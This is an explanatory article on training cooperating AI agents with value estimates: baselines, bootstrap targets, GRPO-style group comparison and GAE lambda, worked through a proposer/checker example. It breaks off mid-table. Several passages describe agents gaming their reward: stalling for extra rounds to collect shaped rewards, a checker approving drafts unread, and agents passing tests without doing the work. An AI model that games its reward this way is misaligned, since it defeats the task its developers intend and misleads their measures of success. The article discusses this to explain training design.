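# Training several AI agents on step-by-step value estimates instead of the final result

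## Final payoffs, value estimates and three ways of using them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (its reward) that measures how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may be programs that play poker or Go against copies of themselves, robots that share a workspace, or language models that divide a task among themselves.

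The final payoff, such as a win or passing tests, is often the only trustworthy number, but it doesn't show which earlier actions deserve the credit. Long tasks make this problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. With one payoff for the whole run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods deal with several agents.

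The alternative is to give agents step scores, which are numbers assigned to individual steps before the interaction ends. Many step scores come from a value estimate, a prediction of how the interaction will turn out from that step on. Training can use this prediction in three different ways, and whether it helps or harms depends a good deal on which.

### A proposer and a checker

An episode is one interaction from the opening position to the end. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in each position. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard models. In a Markov game, the agents act at the same time and each receives a reward after every step. In an extensive-form game, they usually take turns, and they receive payoffs only when the game is over.

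In a small turn-taking example, two language-model agents, a proposer and a checker, work on one task. The proposer acts at turns 1 and 3, and the checker at turns 2 and 4. After turn 4, a set of tests checks the work, and both agents receive a payoff of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. There are no earlier payoffs. In one training episode, a critic (a learned model that produces value estimates) assigns the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 to the positions before the four turns, and the work passes.

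The sampled return at a given turn is the total reward that the agents actually collected from that turn to the end of the episode. Here it is 1 at every turn. (Longer tasks often discount rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Four turns need no discounting.) The true value of a position, V(s), is the average sampled return over endless replays from that position, and the critic's numbers are guesses at that average. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same average when the next action is a. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

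A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action does better than the agent usually does from that position. If the critic is right, the checker's first turn had a negative advantage, because the chance of passing fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

Since they share a payoff, the proposer and the checker play a cooperative game. In a zero-sum game, such as backgammon, one side's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games put no restriction on the payoffs, so the agents' interests may overlap in some places and clash in others. The usual notion of a solution for all of these is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Writing π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, the condition is

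Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every position s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ. Discounted Markov games with finitely many positions and actions always have at least one equilibrium. They may have several, and some can be much worse than others even when everybody wants the same thing. Suppose the work passes 90% of the time if both agents write in notation A, 60% of the time if both write in notation B, and never if they differ. Both agents on B is an equilibrium, because whichever one switches alone brings the chance of passing down to zero.

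### Why a value is not a fact about the position

In the condition above, V depends on the position and on every agent's policy, so the value of the position at turn 4, which the critic puts at 0.8, can change even if the draft stays the same. Suppose the draft has one flaw that would fail the tests, and the checker currently repairs such flaws 80% of the time. The position is then worth 0.8. If more training raises the repair rate to 95%, the position is worth 0.95. If the checker instead drifts into approving drafts without reading them and repairs only 30% of such flaws, the position is worth 0.3.

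For the proposer, the checker is part of the environment, because what happens after the proposer's turn depends on what the checker does next. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each agent's transition probabilities depend on the other agents' policies, so they shift as those agents learn, even when the rules of the underlying environment stay fixed. This is called non-stationarity, and it means that a value estimate can become outdated as the other agents learn.

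When people call a chess or backgammon position winning, they have particular policies in mind, normally best play by both sides. They can leave those policies unstated in a two-player zero-sum game because every equilibrium gives the position the same value. In other games, different equilibria can give the same position different values. In the notation example, the opening position is worth 0.9 at one equilibrium and 0.6 at the other, and a critic can be exactly right about either value.

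### From checkers to backgammon

Programs learned from their own value estimates long before there was a theory of how to do so. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that scored a board by a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. It looked a few moves ahead, took the score of the position it expected to reach, and adjusted the weights to bring the current position's score closer to that one. For self-play, Samuel used two versions of the program. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won.

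Samuel also saw that the program had a weakness, because it could measure its play only by the scoring formula it was trying to improve. He addressed this partly with look-ahead, which makes a crude formula matter less, and partly by having the experimenter fix the term for piece advantage so that learning could not change it. If the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers. Early versions compared new scores with scores saved from before the latest change of weights, which led to oscillation.

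Sutton (1988) named temporal-difference learning and gave the first proofs about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. The paper's introductory example is a forecaster who makes a daily estimate of the chance of rain on Saturday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather, whereas temporal-difference learning compares each forecast with the next day's forecast. If Monday's forecast was 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, the estimate for days like Monday goes up immediately. Using a later estimate in place of the outcome is called bootstrapping.

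Sutton uses a board game to show how learning from a later estimate can work better than learning from the final result. Suppose a position is known from long experience to lose 90% of the time. In one game, a player moves into it from a position never seen before and happens to win. Training on the result would rate the new position as good, whereas training on the next estimate would rate it as bad, which is probably correct because the win came from later luck. Sutton also notes that the later estimate misleads if the bad position does not lose when reached from the new one, because the description of the position then omits relevant information. An agent whose partner remembers earlier turns could easily be in that situation. The convergence proof in the same paper covers simple linear predictors on a process with fixed transition probabilities, but these probabilities change when several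 agents learn at once.

TD-Gammon made people take the method seriously. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a neural network to predict the result of a backgammon game from the board. The network played both sides, choosing the move it rated highest. At each move, training shifted the earlier predictions towards the next one. Training used the actual result only once, after the last move. The network began with random weights, and its first games could run to several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for people. After 200,000 games, with no knowledge of strategy built in, it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions also had hand-made features and a short search. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The dice probably helped,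 since they push self-play into varied positions even if the players don't explore.

### Baseline, bootstrap target, reward

TD-Gammon had no policy apart from its estimates. Many later methods, including those for language models, adjust a policy directly. They follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return J fastest:

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

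The update makes each action more likely in proportion to how well it turns out. Q, the action's expected return, is unknown, so the simplest method uses the sampled return instead. This adds no bias, which is the error that remains however many samples are averaged, but it has high variance, which is the error that averaging reduces. For example, a pass/fail payoff from a position worth 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes 100 episodes to bring the error of the average down to 0.05. With several agents, some of that noise comes from the other agents' choices.

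A value estimate can enter this calculation in three ways. For the episode in which the proposer and the checker passed, they give these numbers:

| Turn | Agent | Value before | Value after | Baseline: payoff minus value before | Bootstrap: value after minus value before | Reward: value after, paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Checker | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
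| 3 | Proposer | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Checker | 0.8 | 1 (the payoff) | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |

As a baseline, the estimate is only something to subtract from the real result. It cannot bias the gradient so long as it does not depend on the action. The proof takes one line. The baseline b(s) contributes

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out where the argument stops: a baseline that varies with the action cannot come outside the sum, and may add bias.

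Subtracting the value estimate from the payoff as a baseline reduces noise. Suppose the proposer uses two openings equally often, and one leads to a pass 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the raw payoff, training makes an opening more likely after each pass and does nothing after a fail. With a baseline of 0.5, a pass counts as +0.5 and a fail as −0.5. For a softmax policy (one adjustable preference per opening), the average push towards the better opening is 0.05 either way, but the variance of a single push falls from about 0.12 to 0.06. If the critic wrongly put the value at 0.3, the average would still be 0.05 and the variance would be 0.07. A baseline has to be far off to do harm. At 2, the variance is about five times what it would be with no baseline, though the average is still 0.05.

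A bootstrap target goes further and replaces the rest of the episode. The score for a turn becomes

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for that step and s′ is the position it leads to. The V(s) in this formula is still a baseline. The risk is in V(s′), which stands in for everything that would have followed.

In turn 2, the checker's first, the two scores have opposite signs. With the baseline alone, the turn gets +0.4 and becomes more likely. With bootstrapping, it gets −0.2 and becomes less likely. If the critic's values of 0.6 before the turn and 0.4 after it are both right, the two methods agree on average, because 40% of episodes from there pass and give +0.4 while the other 60% fail and give −0.6, which averages to −0.2. Bootstrapping reaches that number in one episode. But if the position after the turn is really worth 0.7, the turn was an improvement, and bootstrapping makes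 it less likely every time until the critic changes. The values also have to be right for the current agents, since an estimate that suited an earlier version of the checker can be a biased target now.

*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that replacing the true action value with a learned critic generally removes the guarantee of reaching even a local optimum, except for a special class of critics whose form matches the policy's. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also says that learning an advantage estimate typically introduces bias.

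Training metrics can hide the bias. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compared training a language model's critic on the final reward with training it on a partly bootstrapped target, where lambda, the setting that fixes the weight on real results, was 0.99 out of 1. Training on the final reward gave steadier results, both in the training reward and on a mathematics competition test. Yet the bootstrapped critic's explained variance, a common measure of how much of the variation in the target the critic accounts for, rose quickly to almost 1 while the policy's training stayed unstable. A good part of this agreement arose because the target was partly made of the critic's own estimates. The experiment tested only how the critic was trained, and the policy used a lambda of 0.99 throughout.

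Using the estimate as a reward changes what the agents are trying to maximize, whereas a baseline or a bootstrap target only helps work out how to raise the final payoff. Suppose each turn gives a reward equal to the critic's value for the position it leads to, and the last turn gives the test result. The total reward for the episode above is then 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8. If the agents can ask for extra rounds, each round that changes nothing from the position worth 0.8 adds another 0.8. Ten such rounds add 8, while passing the tests adds 1, so the agents do best by stalling for as long as the rules allow. This can happen even when the critic is accurate, because the chance of passing remains 0.8 throughout if the agents finish properly after the tenth round. Accurate values remove the bias of a bootstrap target, but they can still encourage stalling when used as rewards.

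Such rewards can also change which game the agents are playing. If each agent is rewarded only for its own turns, the proposer earns 0.6 + 0.8 and the checker 0.4 + 1. They no longer share a payoff, so the game is no longer cooperative. The proposer now has a reason to prefer drafts that look promising when it passes them on, rather than drafts that the checker can finish. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that arbitrary changes to a reward can lead to reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score by behaviour that does not serve the intended task. It also describes an exception, potential-based shaping, which rewards only discounted *changes* in some function of the position and leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged.

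## When the final payoff alone is enough

The first decision is whether to use value estimates at all. Without them, training plays an episode to the end, checks the result, and makes every action along the way more likely if the result was good. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the update from one episode τ as

ĝ = r(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where r(τ) is the final payoff and the sum runs over the H steps of the episode. Each ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is a score term (unrelated to a step score). It is the direction that makes the action at step t more likely. If the agents have different payoffs, each one uses its own payoff and the score terms for its own actions. Like any sampled return, the payoff adds no bias, but it multiplies every term, including the terms for actions that made no difference to the result.

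### Noise from long episodes

Proposition 1 in the same paper puts a ceiling on the variance when the payoff stays between 0 and 1 however long the episode lasts. The proof uses the fact that made baselines harmless, namely that a score term averages to zero at any given position. By the time an agent chooses at step 9, the score term for step 3 is already fixed, so the product of the two also averages to zero. When one squares the sum, all the cross terms therefore drop out and only H squared terms remain. If each of these averages at most C, then

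Var(ĝ) ≤ E[ r(τ)² ‖Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)‖² ] ≤ CH

because a payoff of at most 1 cannot enlarge the squares. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of steps. If the agents instead collect a reward at every step, so that the total can grow with the episode, it rises with H³.

For example, the proposer again has two openings, one leading to a pass 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the same preference also governs H − 1 later 50/50 choices that don't affect the result, the average push towards the better opening is still 0.05, but the variance of a single push is 0.125H − 0.0025. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, the size of the average push, takes 49 episodes with one step, 199 with four steps and 3,199 with 64. A baseline of 0.5 roughly halves these figures, but they still grow with H.

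The proof only puts a ceiling on the noise, so Wei and colleagues also measured whether the noise grows with episode length. Their noise scale is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average, which is roughly the batch size at which noise and signal are equal. When they made episodes 40 times longer, from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose 41-fold in Pendulum (swinging up a pole), from 13 to 533, and 28-fold in HalfCheetah (a simulated runner), from 144 to 4,032. They took these measurements on a group-comparison method, described below, that the proof does not formally cover.

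### Noise from the other agents

In a team, an agent's payoff also depends on the other agents' choices. In the earlier example, the checker repairs the draft's one flaw 80% of the time, so the same draft gets a payoff of 1 in about four out of five episodes and 0 in the rest. For that draft, the proposer's training signal has a variance of 0.16, all of it from the checker.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how large this effect can be. They compared two ways of scoring agent i's action. One uses the value of what all the agents did together, and the other uses the value of agent i's action averaged over everything the others might have done. Both give the right gradient on average, but the first has extra variance of up to

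(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage that any one agent's action can have, B is the greatest length of agent i's score term and γ is the discount factor. The bound is linear in the number of other agents. A sampled payoff belongs with the first kind of score, because a playthrough records only the result of what everybody actually did.

In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured how the variance of an agent's gradient estimate grows with the number of agents in a one-step congestion game. Each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources, and all the agents share a penalty for overloading them. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Keeping the estimate's error constant therefore requires more episodes per update as the team grows.

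A pass/fail payoff is always between 0 and 1, so the variance of one agent's update cannot exceed C times the number of its own turns, however many other agents there are. Adding agents instead shrinks the signal, which is the effect of one agent's choice on the chance of passing. In the one-step example above, that effect was 20 percentage points, and 49 episodes were enough. If the agent is one of many and its choice moves the chance by only one point, the same precision relative to the signal takes about 20,000 episodes.

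### Comparing playthroughs from the same start

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to get a baseline without a critic, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method plays the same task G times from the same start and compares the results:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the proposer and the checker attempt one task four times and pass three times. The mean payoff is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and the fail gets −1.73. Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the proposer wrote a sound draft in the failed attempt and the checker spoiled it, the draft also gets −1.73.

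A baseline should be independent of the actions to avoid biasing the gradient, but the group mean includes the playthrough's own payoff. Wei and colleagues show that this only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of playthroughs in the group. With 16 playthroughs, the expected gradient has the same direction and 15/16 of the length. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to tasks on which almost all playthroughs had the same result. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

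When all the payoffs in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. This is a problem on hard tasks. If the agents pass a task 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no pass.

The simplest extension to a team is to compute one advantage per playthrough and apply it to the outputs of every agent that took part, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a version called MAGRPO for language models that respond in parallel, each from its own history. At each turn, all the agents share one advantage, which is the team's total reward from that turn to the end minus the group's average of that total. Unlike GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation or use clipping to limit the size of an update.

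In one test of MAGRPO, two small models wrote a short and a detailed summary of the same Reddit post. After training, they reached a normalised return of 94.5%, compared with 23.2% for parallel writing without this training. This is good evidence that a team can learn from a joint payoff. However, the reward measured length ratios, shared vocabulary and transition words, so the score is weak evidence of the summaries' quality. Liu and colleagues describe MAGRPO as effective on short-horizon tasks.

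### Why developers dropped the critic

GRPO spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used it to train a reasoning model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following a set format. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules checked mathematical answers against a reference and code against test cases. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, although researchers have recently reported strong results with critic-based methods again.

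One advantage of training on the final payoff alone is that it doesn't require training a second model, the critic. A critic for a language model is typically as large as the model it helps to train (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report figures for a coding task with two agents. MAGRPO, which has no critic, took 4.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor and used 93.8 GB of memory, while training with one shared critic took 11.1 hours and used 107.4 GB. The runs with a critic also made 3.5 times as many updates, so the critic itself accounts for only part of the extra time.

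Training on the final payoff alone also avoids the bias that wrong value estimates can introduce. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the final reward is hard to predict from part of a long answer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a team, the prediction must also account for what the other agents will do with the unfinished work.

The same report compares GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a critic alongside the policy. On a set of math problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with lambda at 0.95, a common default, but came close to it with lambda at 1, where the critic is only a baseline. This suggests that bootstrapping caused the harm. With lambda at 1, the critic's main remaining drawback was the extra computing resources it needed.

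### The price of branching at every turn

Group comparison works best at the first turn, when all the playthroughs are in the same position. By the third turn they contain different drafts, and the group average no longer measures what any particular draft is worth. One remedy is branching, in which the agents sample K joint responses from every position they reach until the episode ends. This only works if the designer can copy a half-finished episode.

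In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased and calculate what it costs. Let σ² be the variance with one sample per turn, and count the turns from t = 0. If the estimates from different branches are independent, the variance at turn t is

σ² / K^(H−t)

and the number of model calls for n agents and H turns is

nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

The second formula adds up K joint responses at the first turn, K² at the second and so on, and multiplies by n because each agent writes its own part. For two agents that both respond at each of four turns, the formulas give:

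| Samples per turn | Finished playthroughs | Model calls | Variance at first turn, if independent | Variance at last turn, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 16 | 60 | σ²/16 | σ²/2 |
| 4 | 256 | 680 | σ²/256 | σ²/4 |

With four samples per turn, a four-turn episode takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 joint responses, at two calls each. Longer episodes soon become impractical. Ten turns need 4,092 calls with two samples per turn and about 2.8 million with four. Liu and colleagues used four samples per turn on tasks of one or two turns, but because of this growth they used only two on four-turn building tasks in the game Minecraft.

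The variance figures are also too optimistic. According to a footnote in the paper, the independence assumption is usually hard to satisfy, since histories that begin the same way tend to have similar values. The 256 playthroughs in the last row contain only four samples of the first joint response. In the 60%/40% example, with the raw payoff and no baseline, four samples of the first choice can cut the variance at that choice by a factor of about 8 at most, even if the branches reveal the exact value of each option, whereas the formula gives a factor of 256. Using the same 680 calls for 85 separate playthroughs would cut it by a factor of 85, without the doubtful assumption. Branching is therefore a poor way to reduce noise in general. It is mainly useful for comparing different responses to the same draft, which separate playthroughs rarely allow.

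### Conditions that favour final payoffs

Value estimates are least needed when episodes are short. If each agent writes one response before the team gets a result, there is little need for a critic, because few actions share the payoff and drawing four samples from each of two agents takes only eight calls. Liu and colleagues found that on longer tasks with sparse rewards, MAGRPO needed substantially more samples than training with a shared critic.

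Playthroughs should also take little compute to generate. When Wei and colleagues trained single agents to do command-line tasks, generating playthroughs took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours, not counting the sandboxes in which the agents worked. In such cases, removing the critic saves only a small part of the total compute, while having to collect more playthroughs increases the largest part.

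Large batches help training on the final payoff because they reduce noise but not bias. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, GRPO generally gained on critic-based training as batches grew. Each of those experiments used a single agent, and Yang and Liu's results imply that a larger team may need a larger batch to get the same benefit.

Finally, training needs a reliable way to check the result, since nothing else guides it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. The developers did use one for general helpfulness, where no simple rule could judge the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. More playthroughs do not solve this problem. If a proposer and a checker find a way to pass the tests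 without doing the work, every playthrough that uses it earns the full payoff, and a larger batch only reinforces it more reliably.

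## How far to let the estimate replace the result

A designer who trains a critic must also choose how much of each episode's real result to replace with the critic's estimates. A baseline keeps the whole result, while the bootstrap target in the earlier example replaces everything after the next turn with an estimate. Most methods fall in between and set the amount with lambda (λ), which ranges from 0 to 1.

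### From one-step errors to lambda

The calculation starts from the bootstrap score of the earlier example, also called the one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A finished episode has a value of 0, and the payoff counts as the reward for the last step. In the episode that the proposer and the checker passed, the critic's values were 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Without discounting, the one-step errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

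Training can also wait k steps before it turns to the critic, which gives the k-step estimate:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

This equals δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. For the proposer's first turn, setting k to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the choice of k determines whether the opening looks good or bad.

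Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoided choosing a single k. They averaged all the k-step estimates, giving each one λ times the weight of the one before. The formula itself was older, but their name for it, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), stuck:

Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + …) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

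In an episode that ends, the estimate that reaches the real result gets all the remaining weight. With λ at 0.5, the four estimates for the first turn get weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the weighted average is 0.125. The right-hand form gives the same answer, since 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125.

| Turn | Agent | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | +0.1 | +0.125 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
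| 2 | Checker | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.36 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Proposer | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.59 | +0.6 |
| 4 | Checker | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

When λ is 0, the advantage is the one-step error, and when λ is 1, it is the earlier baseline score (the payoff minus the value before the turn). The last turn gets the same score under every λ because the real result follows it immediately.

The discount factor γ also reduces the influence of later steps. But Schulman and colleagues point out that if the aim is the undiscounted total reward, a γ below 1 adds bias even when the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong.

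### What a wrong value does

Suppose the critic mistakenly values the position before turn 3 at 0.7 instead of 0.4. The one-step errors become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The checker's one-step credit at turn 2 changes from −0.2 to +0.1, so training encourages a turn that made things worse. With λ at 1, the checker's advantage stays at 0.4 because it depends only on the payoff and the value before turn 2. The proposer's λ = 1 advantage at turn 3 falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but this adds no bias because the mistaken value is only a baseline there.

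An error e in the value of the next position shifts the advantage by γ(1 − λ)e. At λ = 0.5, the error of 0.3 moves the checker's advantage by 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.2. An error in the value j steps ahead shifts the advantage by γʲλʲ⁻¹(1 − λ)e.

Errors of this kind tend to persist. A critic that overrates a flawed draft now will probably go on overrating it until the tests run. If the next k positions all carry the same error and there is no discounting, the shifts add up to

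(1 − λᵏ)e

For example, suppose the checker can approve a draft, after which the team passes 40% of the time, or repair it, after which the team passes 60% of the time. Approving is worse by 0.2. The critic values the repaired draft correctly but puts the approved one at 0.7, which is 0.3 too high. In training, approving then appears to differ from repairing by

−0.2 + 0.3(1 − λᵏ)

With two more turns before the tests, the difference has the right sign if λ is above about 0.58. With 64 more turns, λ has to be above 0.983. At the common default of 0.95, the difference over 64 turns is about +0.09, which has the wrong sign, so training favours approving.

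The number of episodes does not appear in this formula, so averaging a million episodes instead of a hundred only measures the wrong figure of +0.09 more precisely. Extra episodes can reduce the bias if they are used to train a better critic, which makes e smaller, but the bias stays the same for any given critic. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because it can stop training from converging even with unlimited samples.

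The reason to accept some bias is that a lower λ reduces noise. With an accurate critic, the one-step errors at different steps are uncorrelated, so without discounting the variance of the advantage is

Var(δₜ) + λ²Var(δₜ₊₁) + λ⁴Var(δₜ₊₂) + …

If 64 steps remain and each error has the same variance, the total variance is 64 times that of a single error at λ = 1, about 10 times at λ = 0.95, and equal to it at λ = 0.

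### Lambda in long episodes

In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, λ usually worked best between 0.9 and 0.99. A two-legged walker did best between 0.96 and 0.99, and λ = 0 gave poor results because of its bias. Values of 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well for learning to stand up. These robots received a reward at every step, so training used plenty of real information even with a fairly low λ.

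A language model usually gets one reward at the end of a response, and training normally treats every token as a separate action. With a λ of 0.95, the final error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the estimate for a token 100 positions earlier. In a response of several thousand tokens, training for the early tokens therefore relies almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, responded by giving the critic and the policy (the actor) separate lambdas. Their critic learned with λ at 1, from the real result, while the policy kept a lower λ to reduce noise. On AIME, the mathematics competition, separate lambdas raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 29.4% to 41.9%. They then kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied only the policy's:

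| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The drop at λ = 1 may be unreliable. Three of the four test scores in that row are identical to those of the run without separate lambdas, so the row may contain a copying error. Other studies found a λ of 1 much less harmful, including *DeepSeek-R1*, where using that value brought PPO's performance close to GRPO's.

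Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy update without adding bias. This is true of the value that the update subtracts, but according to Schulman and colleagues' analysis, the values that replace later rewards still carry the critic's errors into the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1. Training the critic on real results can reduce those errors but doesn't remove them.

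A fixed λ also treats long and short episodes differently. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a λ that depends on the length of the response, H:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

The designer chooses α once, and λ then rises towards 1 as responses get longer. For long episodes, the weight of the real result in the first step's advantage is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length:

| α | λ for 200 steps | λ for 10,000 steps | Weight of the real result at the first step |
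|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.998 | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | 0.9875 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

*VAPO* used an α of 0.05, so the result still had almost no direct effect on how early tokens were trained, but it reached further back than with a fixed λ of 0.95. Its weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over αH steps, which is 500 tokens in a 10,000-token response, compared with about 20 tokens at the fixed λ. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 without the length-adaptive λ, 33 without separate lambdas and 11 without pretraining the critic. With such a small α, the method depends heavily on a good critic.

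*Best Practice Critic Optimization* used a larger α of 0.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on a separate competition test fell after an early peak. With λ at 1, accuracy did not fall this way, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive version gave the best compromise. Earlier in the same study, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 was enough to make stable training unstable, until the developers restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards.

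### When a larger batch makes the critic unnecessary

Whether some bias is worth accepting depends on the amount of noise, and therefore on the batch size. Wei and colleagues studied the two together in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Every run trained a single agent. They compared GRPO with PPO, changing only how the policy update calculated advantages. PPO used the length-adaptive λ with an α of 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping), 0.5 or 1.5 (light bootstrapping), and its critic always learned from real results.

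Their analysis describes each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it is 1 if the two point the same way. The noise scale v is, as before, the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is roughly

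c / √(1 + v/B)

The batch gradient is the method's average gradient μ plus noise, and its average squared length is ‖μ‖²(1 + v/B). Its component along the true gradient has an average length of c‖μ‖, and dividing that by the batch gradient's typical length gives the formula. A larger batch shrinks v/B but cannot raise the cosine above c.

When PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, it can lead at small batches and lose at large ones. Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes it:

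B* = (c²_PPO · v_GRPO − c²_GRPO · v_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

In an invented example, GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 episodes per batch, the expected cosine is 0.16 for GRPO and 0.24 for PPO. With 100,000, it is 0.98 for GRPO and 0.80 for PPO. The two are equal at about 4,300 episodes. If lighter bootstrapping changes PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 2,000, that point moves to about 16,500.

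Wei and colleagues checked the formula in the two control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where about two million episodes gave a close approximation of the true gradient. The predicted cosines had a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO lost more alignment as training went on.

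The training runs largely followed the same pattern. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO matched or beat PPO. Wei and colleagues counted a lead only if it was more than twice its standard error.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
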